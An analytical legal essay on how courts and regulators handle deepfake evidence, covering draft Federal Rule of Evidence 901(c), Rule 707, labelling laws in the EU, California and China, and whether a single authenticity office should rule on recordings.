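One sentence in the May report mistakenly puts the burden of proving authenticity on the opponent, the party challenging the item. The draft text, the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), and a summary by the law firm Baker Botts all put that burden on the proponent.

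The draft's main change is the heavier burden on the proponent. Under its explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily meet that burden, because a good deepfake can fool the witness too. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, said the draft would have changed the results in *Burnley* and *M.S.* The recorded call in *Burnley* would have needed more than testimony from a witness who knew the voice. The ordinary standard would have applied to the videos in *M.S.* unless somebody had first produced evidence that they were fake.

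The note treats witnesses too much alike. A deepfake can fool a colleague who recognises the mayor's voice, but not an employee who says she filmed him in his office, because she knows whether she did. She may be lying, but cross-examination can test that. The word "ordinarily" leaves judges room to distinguish between these witnesses, though the note would be clearer if it gave both examples.

Committee members agreed in May that the notice could be oral and should go to all other parties. A judge could excuse a party from giving early notice if it discovers the problem during the trial. Early notice would give a prosecutor time to look for the phone or the source, and would make it harder for a defendant to change his story about what is wrong with the recording.

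The draft also covers items that need no witness under Rule 902, such as newspapers and certified digital records. If a camera company certified how its product signs pictures, the certificate would not protect a signed picture from a well-supported challenge. The judge would weigh the signature along with the other evidence.

An earlier version, in an agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024), covered only audio and video but defined AI very broadly. The current version covers any item, including documents, but only if the alleged fabrication involved generative AI. Its definition of generative AI comes from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Capra described the wording as a starting point.

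The draft covers only generative AI, so it applies if the mayor says that AI invented the scene, but it may not if he says that someone cut out his refusal, because ordinary editing software can do that. The draft also doesn't define "fabricated". If an opponent argued that a phone had fabricated part of a picture by sharpening it, the judge would have to decide whether that counts.

### Facts that could support a challenge

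Capra's memo of 15 September 2026 suggested adding a list to the note of facts that could support the opponent's case for fabrication. According to Brinsa, the list has eight entries:

- metadata that is missing or looks wrong
- timestamps that don't agree
- edits or compression traces that nobody has explained
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
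- faults in the sound or its synchronisation with the picture
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Several of these facts, such as a missing original, are as common in genuine leaks as in forged ones. The note could tell judges to ask whether a fact is unusual for genuine recordings of the same kind. Missing metadata would then be some evidence of forgery in a video taken directly from a suspect's phone, but almost none in a video that had passed through a messaging app.

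The entry on AI tools has a different flaw. In a bribery trial, the proponent is the prosecutor, who did not make the video. Her office's use of AI to draft letters has no bearing on whether the recording is genuine, but the source's use of a video generator would matter a great deal.

Independent evidence that contradicts the item is the most useful of the eight, since an innocent person is much more likely to have it.

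### The genuine mayor video as a prosecution exhibit

Suppose a prosecutor charges the mayor with bribery and offers the newspaper's copy of the genuine video. A colleague recognises the mayor's office and voice, but the employee who filmed him has not come forward. If the mayor's lawyer says only that AI made the video, the challenge fails. The judge applies the ordinary standard, and the jury sees the video if the prosecutor has enough supporting evidence.

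A sworn denial is harder to classify. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, suggested that a defendant might shift the burden fairly easily by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Capra answered that the judge would have to find the statement sufficient and that a simple claim would not do. Furman seems to be right about the draft, because a reasonable jury can believe a sworn denial. The mayor would risk prosecution for perjury, but less than by testifying at trial, because under Rule 104(d) a criminal defendant who testifies on a preliminary question does not become subject to cross-examination on the rest of the case.

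If a litigant who claims a file is a deepfake has money, he can hire an expert, who can truthfully report that the file has no metadata, that nobody has produced the original and that one detection program flagged the face. That would probably be enough to shift the burden.

The judge must then decide how likely it is that the video is authentic. Suppose she starts at 60%, and the colleague's recognition raises this to 64%, as in the earlier example of a witness who can't reliably tell a voice from its clone. If she thinks the expert's findings are twice as likely for a forgery as for a genuine recording, her estimate falls to 47%, and she excludes the video even though it is genuine.

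The prosecutor can still win this argument with evidence from outside the file. If bank records show the payment discussed in the video, and the judge thinks such records are five times as likely if the video is genuine as if it is fake, her estimate rises from 47% to 82%. Testimony from the employee, with her phone, would raise it at least as much. The recordings most at risk are those with an anonymous source and no corroborating evidence.

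Under the draft, a guilty defendant's expert might therefore prevent jurors from seeing the video, whereas today the expert can only make them doubt it. This larger gain makes a false denial worth attempting even if the defendant is more likely to be exposed.

### A forged video and a defendant who can't pay

In the opposite case, the video is a deepfake, the colleague sincerely mistakes a cloned voice for the real one, and the forger knew about a real payment. The defendant can't afford a forensic examiner. If the judge requires more than the defendant's sworn denial, the defendant can't shift the burden, and the forgery goes to the jury under the ordinary standard.

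An innocent defendant who cannot afford to produce evidence of fabrication is no worse off than under current law, but he does not get the new protection. Lowering the requirement so that a sworn denial is enough would help him, but it would also help every guilty defendant willing to swear falsely.

Some evidence costs little, such as travel records, but they help only if the prosecutor says when the meeting took place.

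The Criminal Justice Act lets a federal judge authorise public payment for an expert when a criminal defendant needs one for an adequate defence and can't afford to hire one. A salaried official might earn too much to qualify but still be unable to pay for weeks of forensic work. Defendants in civil cases have no comparable right.

A judge could also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, which allows public funds to cover the fee in a criminal case. This would help an innocent defendant who has no money and stop a guilty one from trying examiners until one supported him. A neutral examiner would still have only the compressed copy, but her doubts would be more credible than those of an expert the mayor chose. The present draft does not mention such appointments, but the committee could recommend them in the note.

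### Other designs

| Design | Who must act first | What the judge decides | Can the jury still reject the recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), now in force | The proponent | Whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine | Yes |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | The opponent, with evidence of fabrication | Whether it is more likely than not authentic | Yes |
| Grimm and Grossman's proposal | The opponent, with evidence of fabrication or alteration | Whether its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect | Yes |
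| Delfino's proposal | The proponent | Whether it is authentic | No |
| Louisiana's law | The lawyer offering it | Whether the lawyer took reasonable care | Yes |

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who teaches at Duke, and Maura Grossman proposed their own Rule 901(c) before the committee wrote its draft. In the version the committee heard in April 2024, the opponent had to show that an electronic item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The proponent then had to show that its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect on the opponent. A later version required the opponent to show only that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated or altered the item.

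e-Discovery Team reports that Capra did not like the proposal. The balancing test makes little sense for a wholly fabricated item. If a judge has found that the mayor video is probably fake, the importance a genuine video would have had is not a good reason to admit it. The test works better for altered items. For example, if a shopkeeper brightened dark security footage, a judge could sensibly admit it because the change helps jurors see and misleads nobody.

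Grimm and Grossman's 2024 proposal puts the burden on the opponent to show that the item is probably fake, while the committee's draft puts the burden on the proponent to show that it is probably real. If the judge thinks the chances are exactly even, the opponent fails under the 2024 proposal and the proponent fails under the committee's draft.

Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, has proposed that the judge, not the jury, decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic. Jurors would have to accept the judge's finding. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* covers her proposal among those the committee declined to adopt in 2024.

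Delfino's design would do the most to stop a guilty mayor's lawyer from exploiting general fear of deepfakes, since she could no longer argue that the video was fake. But if the judge made a mistake, an innocent defendant could not ask the jury to correct it. The design may also be unconstitutional in criminal trials. In *Crane v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a defendant could tell the jury about the circumstances of his confession even after the judge had ruled it voluntary. Furman made the same comparison to confessions when he explained why jurors would still hear the dispute under draft Rule 901(c).

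Any rule that gives judges more power relies on their ability to use it, and the experiment described by Legal Theory Blog gives reason to doubt that ability. Capra answers that judges see many cases and will gain experience. But courts rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong, so that experience is likely to teach judges little. The stronger defence of judicial screening is that a judge can examine bank records, phones and witnesses, and need not rely on how a video looks.

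Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025, in force since August 2025, regulates lawyers rather than exhibits. A lawyer must use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. One who knew, or should have known, that an item was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without disclosing that. The duty falls on someone who could lose a professional licence, and it applies before the other side has to spend anything.

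The duty has gaps, however. It is in the state's Code of Civil Procedure, so it is aimed at civil cases and would not govern the mayor's bribery trial. People who represent themselves have no lawyer to check their exhibits. The duty also applies only to lawyers who offer evidence, not to those who falsely call the other side's evidence fake, though courts can punish such false claims under more general rules on lawyers' conduct.

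Other states have moved more slowly. The agenda of the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed state versions of Rules 707 and 901 as drafts in January 2025. Elsewhere the law in force comes mostly from state versions of Rule 901 and decisions such as *Amyda* in Iowa and *M.S.* in New York, which take opposing approaches. Canada has chosen guidance that, as Lee notes, does not bind judges and relies on existing tools such as cross-examination. Guidance is quicker to revise than a rule, but it can't raise the standard that a recording must meet.

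### Why Rule 707 does not cover deepfakes

The committee's second AI proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine. Suppose a police employee runs a face recognition program and testifies that it matched the defendant, but she does not know how it works. The party offering the match admits that software produced it, and the dispute is about whether the software is reliable. A party offering a deepfake denies that AI was involved and claims that a camera recorded a real event, so that party will not invoke a rule for AI output.

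Rule 707, as published for comment in August 2025, would have applied the reliability tests for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* notes that the proposed rule exempted simple scientific instruments. Of the 59 written comments the committee received, three gave unqualified support, 27 supported the rule with changes and 27 opposed it.

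The committee's revision replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and dropped the exemption. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how a system produced its result, unless other proof, such as convincing validation studies, showed that the system was reliable. It would also require notice to the other side.

Rule 707 would still matter in a deepfake dispute if someone offered a detector's score without an expert. A prosecutor could not tell jurors that software rated the mayor video 92% likely to be authentic without showing that the program worked on compressed clips and on video from recent generators. The *DF26* results suggest that few detectors could do that. The mayor would face the same requirement if he offered the jury a score. The drafts do not make clear whether he could still use one to persuade the judge that fabrication was possible.

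Grimm and Grossman had tried to address machine evidence by replacing the word "accurate" in Rule 901(b)(9) with "valid and reliable". Scientists call a method reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures the right thing. *e-Discovery Team* explains the difference with the example of a shooter who always hits the same wrong spot. Similarly, a detector that flags the genuine mayor video as fake on every run is reliable but not valid.

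Openly enhanced recordings would fall under Rule 707. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) discusses *State v. Puloka*, in which a Washington state court excluded a phone video that the defence had enhanced with AI. Nobody hid the enhancement, so the question was what the software had done to the picture. The paper argues that judges have to improvise without a uniform standard.

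### Whether to act now

The committee is waiting mainly because few courts have faced the problem, as the survey of federal judges suggested. But the problem may be greater in state courts. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images, and Furman pointed out that state courts use the federal rules as a model.

How much the number of fakes matters depends on which errors the rule prevents and causes. Take 100 disputed recordings, each with a witness who recognises someone in it, so all of them would go to the jury today. Suppose that 30% of people who falsely deny a recording can produce enough evidence to shift the burden, and 60% of real victims of fakes can. Suppose also that the judge then excludes a third of the genuine recordings she reviews and two-thirds of the fakes.

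If 10 of the 100 are fake, the rule keeps out four fakes and nine genuine recordings. If 40 are fake, it keeps out 16 fakes and six genuine recordings. In the first case, the rule is worthwhile only if admitting a fake does more than 2.25 times as much harm as excluding a genuine recording. That may well be true when prosecutors use the recording to convict someone, but it is much less obvious in a contract dispute between two companies, where either mistake costs one of them money.

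Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, said that prosecutors and courts had handled edited evidence for years under the existing rules. A committee member added that forgeries have always been hard to detect and that offering one is a crime. Furman agreed that courts had handled forgery capably, but he thought AI was different because deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive when jurors can see or hear them. Grimm similarly told *Law360* in 2024 that there had never been fake evidence "that so many people could produce so convincingly".

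When one member asked whether judges could shift the burden without an amendment, another pointed out that good judgement can't overcome the low standard in the existing rules.

The Justice Department also objected to the draft's likely effects. Shapiro expected more deepfake claims, delayed trials and a routine need for government experts. She predicted that judges would seldom enforce the notice duty against criminal defendants, who don't want to reveal their strategy. Capra replied that an unsupported allegation would change nothing, and that he had added the notice duty at the department's own suggestion.

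She also asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if AI fakes were undetectable. Capra pointed to other signs, such as which device an item came from or whether it was found among genuine items. The complaints that a challenge would be too easy and too hard can both be right, because it could be easy for a guilty defendant who has an expert and hard for an innocent one who doesn't.

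A committee member worried that the rule would treat the two sides of a criminal case differently. She imagined a defendant playing a deepfake that discredited a cooperating witness and that prosecutors had not seen before trial. Capra thought the draft would help the government in that situation because, once prosecutors credibly challenged the video, the defence would have to persuade the judge that it was authentic. Current law would let the jury see it on much weaker evidence of authenticity.

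Rene Valladares, the federal public defender on the committee, wanted to publish the draft for comment because he thought the problem was coming to federal courts, and he saw no harm in asking the public. His position is understandable, since a higher standard for prosecution exhibits helps defendants, whether or not they are honest. Another member objected that the committee normally publishes a text when it is ready to propose it, and that publishing one to gather information would mislead people.

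Corporate litigators are more doubtful. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents business interests in debates about court rules, asked the committee to consider whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary and how to make them workable for companies as technology changes. A company that relies on security footage from hundreds of shops has reason to fear a rule that lets opponents demand stronger proof. The draft limits that burden by requiring opponents to produce evidence against the footage first, but this would offer little protection if a sworn denial were enough.

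On balance, the draft is not ready to adopt, because it leaves open what effect a sworn denial has and who pays for experts. Judges, defenders and companies could usefully comment on both questions, which is a reason to publish the text soon.

### The timetable

In May 2025 the committee decided to finish a text and hold it back until courts needed it, a plan reflected in the title of UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. The May 2026 report describes the aim as having a rule ready to go without delay. But a finished draft saves only the time needed to write it, because a proposed rule must still go out for public comment and then pass through two committees, the Judicial Conference, and the Supreme Court before Congress has a chance to block it. A change to Rule 801 that was already in the pipeline in May 2025 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according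 to minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | The committee heard from experts on proposed rules, including Grimm and Grossman's |
| 8 November 2024 | It considered its own two-step draft of Rule 901(c) |
| May 2025 | It held back Rule 901(c) and approved Rule 707 for publication |
| 5 November 2025 | It met mostly online during a government shutdown |
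| 7 May 2026 | It postponed both rules until the autumn |
| 15 September 2026 | Capra circulated his memo on Rule 901(c) |
| 15 October 2026 | The committee heard a panel on deepfakes in Boston |

Attendees at the November 2025 meeting said that staff furloughs had slowed the work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* (2025). By May 2026 members disagreed enough that Furman proposed a small conference with technical experts and trial lawyers, and the committee agreed without a vote. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee above it, wanted members to first ask whether there was a problem to solve and why the rule should treat generative AI differently from other forgery. The Justice Department was preparing a survey of administrative law judges, who decide matters such as benefit claims, and hoped for results in September.

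Furman told committee members in May that the rule could not take effect before 1 December 2028 even if they published it that summer. They did not publish it, so on the same schedule the earliest date is now 1 December 2029. Congress could legislate sooner, but the committee's staff reported in May that no pending bill would directly affect the evidence rules.

At the October panel, an OpenAI lawyer doubted that reliable detection would ever exist. Draft Rule 901(c) was still unapproved in early December 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

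The proposal that did move forward would amend Rule 104, which governs how judges decide preliminary questions. It is open for comment until 15 February 2027. The amended Rule 104(a) would state that a proponent must prove preliminary facts by a preponderance "unless otherwise provided in these rules". Rule 901(a) does provide otherwise, so the amendment would not raise the standard for recordings.

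The amended Rule 104(b) would require a proponent to show that a jury could reasonably find the evidence relevant. It would drop the phrase about proof sufficient to support a finding, which the committee calls confusing, but draft Rule 901(c) would use the same phrase to set the opponent's burden.

For now, Baker Botts advises litigators to raise AI evidence issues early in a case. Judges can require this by setting a pretrial deadline for any claim that a recording is fake.

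## One authority or several

A judge's ruling on the mayor video would bind only the parties to that case. A newspaper, a platform and a foreign court could each reach a different answer about the same 40-second video, and the mayor could quote whichever answer suited him. A country could try to prevent this by creating an authenticity office with the sole power to declare recordings genuine or fake for everyone.

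### The case for an authenticity office

The argument for such an office has four premises:

1. People need a settled answer.
2. Few of them can check a recording for themselves.
3. One expert body can be more reliable than many scattered judgements.
4. That body can stay independent of the people in the recordings.

Voters need a settled answer because they have to choose on Sunday, whether or not they know if the mayor took a bribe. Land registries show the value of a settled answer, since buyers can rely on the register even though it contains some mistakes. But this works because the law treats the registered person as the owner, and no law can make a fake video real. A plain verdict would also serve people badly when they need different levels of confidence, like the editor who needs 75% and the auditor who needs 20%. The office could publish a probability and its reasons along with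 the verdict, but most news reports would probably mention only the verdict.

The experiments on viewers, lawyers and judges support the claim that few people can check for themselves whether a recording is authentic. But people who can't judge a recording can't easily judge the office that rules on it either. Like forensic examiners, the office would have to prove its accuracy in blind tests, with outsiders publishing its score.

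A majority vote among several laboratories can be more reliable than a single office. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if judges are equally competent, right more often than not, and make unrelated mistakes, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one alone. If three laboratories are each right about 80% of recordings and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and the office would have to match that. In practice a vote adds less, because laboratories that work from the same compressed copy will often make the same mistakes. A stronger argument for the office is that a law could let it demand the phone and the original file, which no private laboratory can do.

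Independence is the weakest part of the argument, because the people who appoint and pay the office's members are often the ones in the recordings. An office might rule correctly on 95% of ordinary recordings but call every recording that embarrasses the government a fake. If those made up 5% of its cases, its overall accuracy would still be about 90%, but its rulings would be worthless in the cases where the public most needed them.

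Supporters of a single authority appointed by the government can point out that governments also appoint judges and election officials, some of whom rule against them. Fixed terms, a protected budget, and a rule that members withdraw from cases involving whoever appointed them would help keep it independent. But if the government appointed all the members, the whole office would have to withdraw from any case about the government, and a second authority would have to decide it.

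### Labelling laws in Europe, California and China

The main labelling laws require people who make or distribute AI media to label it, but they do not create an office that can rule on whether other people's recordings are authentic.

| Rule | Who must act | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide generators | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market |
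| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of large generators | 2 August 2026 |
| The same Act, on distribution | Large platforms, and sites that host generators for download | 1 January 2027 |
| The same Act, on capture | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | 1 January 2028 |
| China's labelling measures | Generators and platforms | 1 September 2025 |

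#### The European Union

Under Article 50, a company that provides a generator must mark its output so that software can recognise it. An organisation or professional who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose this to viewers in a form they can notice without special tools. An amendment gave companies that provide older generators until 2 December to start marking, according to the law firm Garrigues. Cooley, another law firm, says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

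Article 50 leaves the person who made an item to judge whether it is a deepfake. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) tell the user of the AI system to decide this by comparing the result with the person, place or event it imitates. The test is objective, so an item can be a deepfake even if nobody meant to deceive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

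These duties barely help the mayor's newspaper. Article 50 doesn't apply to a genuine video, because no generator made it. If the video is forged, the duty to label falls on the forger, who will ignore it. A platform that only passes the clip on has no labelling duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to keep any marks on the clip.

The nearest thing to an official ruling would come from a complaint to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that checks product safety. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The authority can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. Before fining someone over an unlabelled deepfake, it would have to decide that AI had made it. That decision could help an innocent mayor if somebody identified the forger. But if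 the authority dismissed a guilty mayor's complaint, that would not mean it had declared the video genuine, since it might have dismissed the complaint because it didn't know who had published the video.

The EU relies on a voluntary code for the technical details. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in most images, audio and video. Each company must also offer a tool that recognises its own marks, free for the press and fact-checkers. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign must satisfy national authorities in some other way, and different authorities will assess them individually.

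A newspaper could run the mayor video through all these tools and find no match. If it was 60% confident beforehand that the video was genuine, and the tools recognise half of all fakes, its confidence would rise to 75%, just enough for the editor to publish. But a forger out to ruin the mayor would probably choose a generator that adds no marks. If the tools catch only one in ten such forgeries, the newspaper's confidence would rise to only about 63%. Software that looks for signs of AI without relying on marks could fill the gap, but Bontcheva and colleagues judged it too immature to require.

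Users can download a tool's result as a signed record containing the time and a hash of the file they submitted. A guilty mayor could run the genuine video through an AI editor, submit the edited copy, and get a valid record of AI manipulation. The newspaper could respond by showing that the hash in his record doesn't match the file it published.

#### California

California's rules cover more of the steps between camera and screen. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that a company whose generator has more than a million monthly users must now put a hidden disclosure, giving the system's name and the date, in every image, video and audio clip. The company must also offer users a visible label and the public a free tool that recognises its output. SB 1000, an amendment still pending in August, would drop the million-user threshold and the visible-label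 requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000* (2026), records that the state Senate passed the amendment by 33 votes to 1.

From January 2027, large social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services will have to check what they distribute for provenance data and show users what it contains. They must not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final wording of these duties, which the governor approved on 30 September. Platforms must show whether the data identifies an item as AI-made or camera-made, so they report someone else's statement and don't have to decide whether it is true.

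The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 to add, by default, a hidden disclosure of the maker, model, date and time. This could help the employee prove that her phone made the video, though unsigned video from older phones would look more suspect.

The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a new violation, but private citizens can't sue. If a platform stripped the data from the mayor video, the city attorney might have to decide whether to act on evidence against the mayor, who sits on the council that employs the city attorney. The attorney general could act instead, which is a good reason to let more than one official enforce the law. The Trump administration, which opposes much state regulation of AI, might challenge the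 Act, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports.

#### China

China's measures come closest to letting someone rule on another person's file. AI generation services must add visible labels and hidden ones in the metadata, and platforms must check uploads for them. A platform marks an item as AI-generated if it finds a hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if it finds none but the user says AI made the item, and as suspected of being AI-generated if the user says nothing but the platform detects traces of generation.

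The "suspected" label is a judgement about a file whose maker has declared nothing. If a detector wrongly flagged genuine footage of a corrupt official, he could cite the platform's label in his defence. Platforms answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online censorship, so they would have little reason to hurry to remove a label that helped an official.

### American limits on official rulings

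Election laws go beyond labelling, because they require somebody to decide which media is deceptive. More than 30 American states had passed laws on AI deepfakes in political advertising by June 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation*). Some require disclaimers, some ban synthetic media meant to deceive voters, and some let candidates sue.

Federal courts have struck down several of them under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the maker of a parody advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris challenged California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election media and allowed satire only with a label as large as the biggest text on the screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down the following year. Courts have since rejected Hawaii's law, also because of its effect on satire.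 Montana's was rejected in September 2026, although Mills describes that ruling as narrow.

A second California law, AB 2655, gave platforms the decision. It required large platforms to remove or label materially deceptive election content and to take reports from residents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. X sued, and Mendez held in 2025 that AB 2655 was barred by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. His ruling concerns who can be liable for a post, so it doesn't show that every duty to label would violate the First Amendment. The dispute was still on appeal in March 2026, when a brief published by the law firm Cahill (2026) argued that Section 230 protects the platforms.

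The Supreme Court had already limited the government's power to punish false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the lead opinion warned against an Orwellian Ministry of Truth. That opinion also suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners so that anyone could check such claims.

An American authenticity office could probably announce that it believed the mayor video was fake, because the government may speak for itself. It would run into constitutional trouble if it punished people for continuing to say that the video was real. The database idea also suggests that, instead of issuing verdicts, a city could more usefully publish the mayor's calendar, city hall entry logs and records of payments to contractors for other people to compare with the video.

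### When the state is in the recording

A government can have a much stronger motive than a mayor to deny that footage is real. In August 2009, the British broadcaster Channel 4 aired phone footage that appeared to show Sri Lankan soldiers shooting bound, naked prisoners. Sri Lanka's government called it a fake and presented four experts who agreed. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, doubted their impartiality because two belonged to the army, and he asked three outside specialists to examine the footage.

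In January 2010 Alston reported that the specialists' findings strongly suggested the video was authentic. A forensic pathologist had studied how the victims' bodies reacted, a firearms expert had studied the weapons and a video analyst had looked for editing. They could not explain a few details, including a date in the file that fell two months after the war ended. Sri Lanka continued to dispute the footage, but people elsewhere had a second opinion from outside its government. If only the government had had the authority to declare recordings authentic, its own experts' finding would have been final.

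Slovenia had a milder form of the problem when the prime minister's office withheld the foreign laboratory's findings and voters had no independent official to ask.

Governments make deepfakes too. The labelling duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act don't apply when the law authorises using the AI system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The exemption makes sense for a police officer posing as a buyer in a fraud case, but an authenticity office in the same government might then have to choose between exposing the operation and vouching for a fake.

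### Industry as certifier

The companies on C2PA's steering committee, such as Google and Meta, are less likely than governments to have a stake in a leaked video of a mayor. Their conflicts of interest are commercial, though they would also have a stake in a leaked video of one of their own executives.

Companies that help write a standard can gain influence over the law. California's platform duties cover only data that follows "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". C2PA's standard is the obvious candidate, and Google and Meta help to write it, so they help to define their own legal duties. A standard that is cheap for them to follow might be a poor one for a leaker. Legislators would find this hard to spot because the relevant choices are in technical documents.

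Companies also gain from appearing responsible. Google signed the EU code in July 2026. The announcement, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026), also promoted C2PA and Google's SynthID watermark, and named Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among the partners. Wide use of a shared watermark would help the public, but it would also make rivals depend on Google's technology. EU regulators may treat following the code as a reason to reduce a fine.

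If C2PA rejects a company's camera, checking software may treat the company as an unknown signer. California's law offers some help because its platform duties depend on the specification, not on C2PA's trust list. A platform should therefore preserve and display an excluded maker's data if the data follows the specification. But the law doesn't give the maker a right to join the list or to sue.

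An excluded American maker's main remedy outside C2PA's own procedures would be antitrust law, which is slow. In 1980, steel companies recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The association's board rejected an appeal from a plastics manufacturer, Indian Head, because nobody had broken the voting rules. Indian Head sued and won, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel companies from antitrust law in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*.

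A camera would be obsolete by the end of a long appeal, so a fair process would need a deadline of weeks. It would also need written reasons and a panel whose members don't work for the applicant's competitors. Photographers should be able to appeal as well, because a rejected camera makes their pictures look less trustworthy.

### Dividing the question

Instead of a single office, different bodies could determine where a recording came from, whether anyone changed it and whether the event happened, since each question requires different evidence. The newspaper knows its source. An examiner with the file and the phone can look for changes. A court can question the contractor and order a bank to produce records.

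Each body would rule only on its own question and state the exact claim it had tested. This would limit the damage a corrupt or mistaken body could do, and each body could give its answer without waiting for the others.

| Question | Election-eve leak | Criminal trial | War-crimes archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | The newspaper, within hours | Witnesses and an examiner, before or during trial | The archive, when the file arrives |
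| Did anyone change it? | A panel of examiners, provisionally, within a day or two | An examiner with the phone, before trial | The archive, on arrival and at regular intervals |
| Did the event happen? | Usually nobody before the vote | The jury | A court, perhaps decades later |

#### An election-eve leak

If the mayor video arrives on Thursday and the vote is on Sunday, the newspaper could meet the employee on Friday and look at the original on her phone. A panel of examiners could report on Saturday that it found no sign of AI generation or cutting. Nobody would have had time to test a claim that the mayor was joking or trying to expose the bribe. The newspaper could publish the two answers it had and say that the third question was still open.

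An authenticity office would have to issue an overall verdict on Saturday from incomplete evidence, or say nothing until voting ended. A wrong verdict would be worse than a newspaper's error because it would have the state's authority behind it. In a country like Slovakia, where the law bans election coverage just before the vote, the press might be unable to correct it in time.

Divided authority works in this case because the employee cooperates. If the video stays anonymous, the newspaper can't say where it came from, and the examiners have only a compressed copy. In that case, no arrangement of authorities would produce a good answer by Sunday, so the newspaper should spend its time on the payment records.

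#### A criminal trial

A trial already divides the work among examiners, witnesses, a judge and a jury, but one body gives the verdict. An authenticity office would fit awkwardly into a trial. Under Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a criminal defendant can use the findings of an official investigation against the government, but prosecutors cannot use them against the defendant. So the mayor could show the jury the office's finding that the video was fake, but the prosecutor could not rely on a finding that it was genuine.

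The prosecutor would have to call the examiner who did the work, so that the mayor's lawyer could cross-examine her. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a laboratory's sworn certificates can't replace the analyst's testimony unless the defendant has had a chance to question her. The jury would therefore hear almost the same evidence with or without the office, though the office could still help by supplying well-trained, publicly funded examiners.

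#### A war-crimes archive

An archive of war footage receives thousands of clips before anyone knows which will matter. The people who filmed them may die or disappear, so the archive has to ask immediately where each clip came from. It can record who sent each file, compute its hash, obtain a time stamp and keep the original. It should renew the time stamps before their cryptography becomes weak. Copies in several countries would prevent one government from destroying the evidence.

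A court can decide later whether a clip shows a particular crime. In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied partly on execution videos from social media. An archive would be unwise to declare at the start that a clip showed a crime by a named unit, because any mistake would help the defence attack its other records. A single national office would be the worst choice to make that judgment if the accused worked for the same state.

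### When authorities disagree

A serious weakness of divided authority is that disagreement gives a denier something to cite. If three laboratories examine a genuine video, and each is right 80% of the time with independent errors, there is a 49% chance that at least one will call it fake, compared with 20% for a single laboratory. The majority would be wrong only 10% of the time, but someone guilty of what the video shows needs only one favourable report to dispute it.

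Giving each body a different question reduces direct contradictions, but people can still confuse the answers. For example, if an examiner finds that someone cut two seconds from the start of the mayor video, the mayor can announce that experts have found it "manipulated".

An honest single office would face much of the same problem. The German report on the Slovenian recordings came from one laboratory, and each side could still quote half of it. A single office could avoid giving deniers such material only by leaving out true findings, which would be worse.

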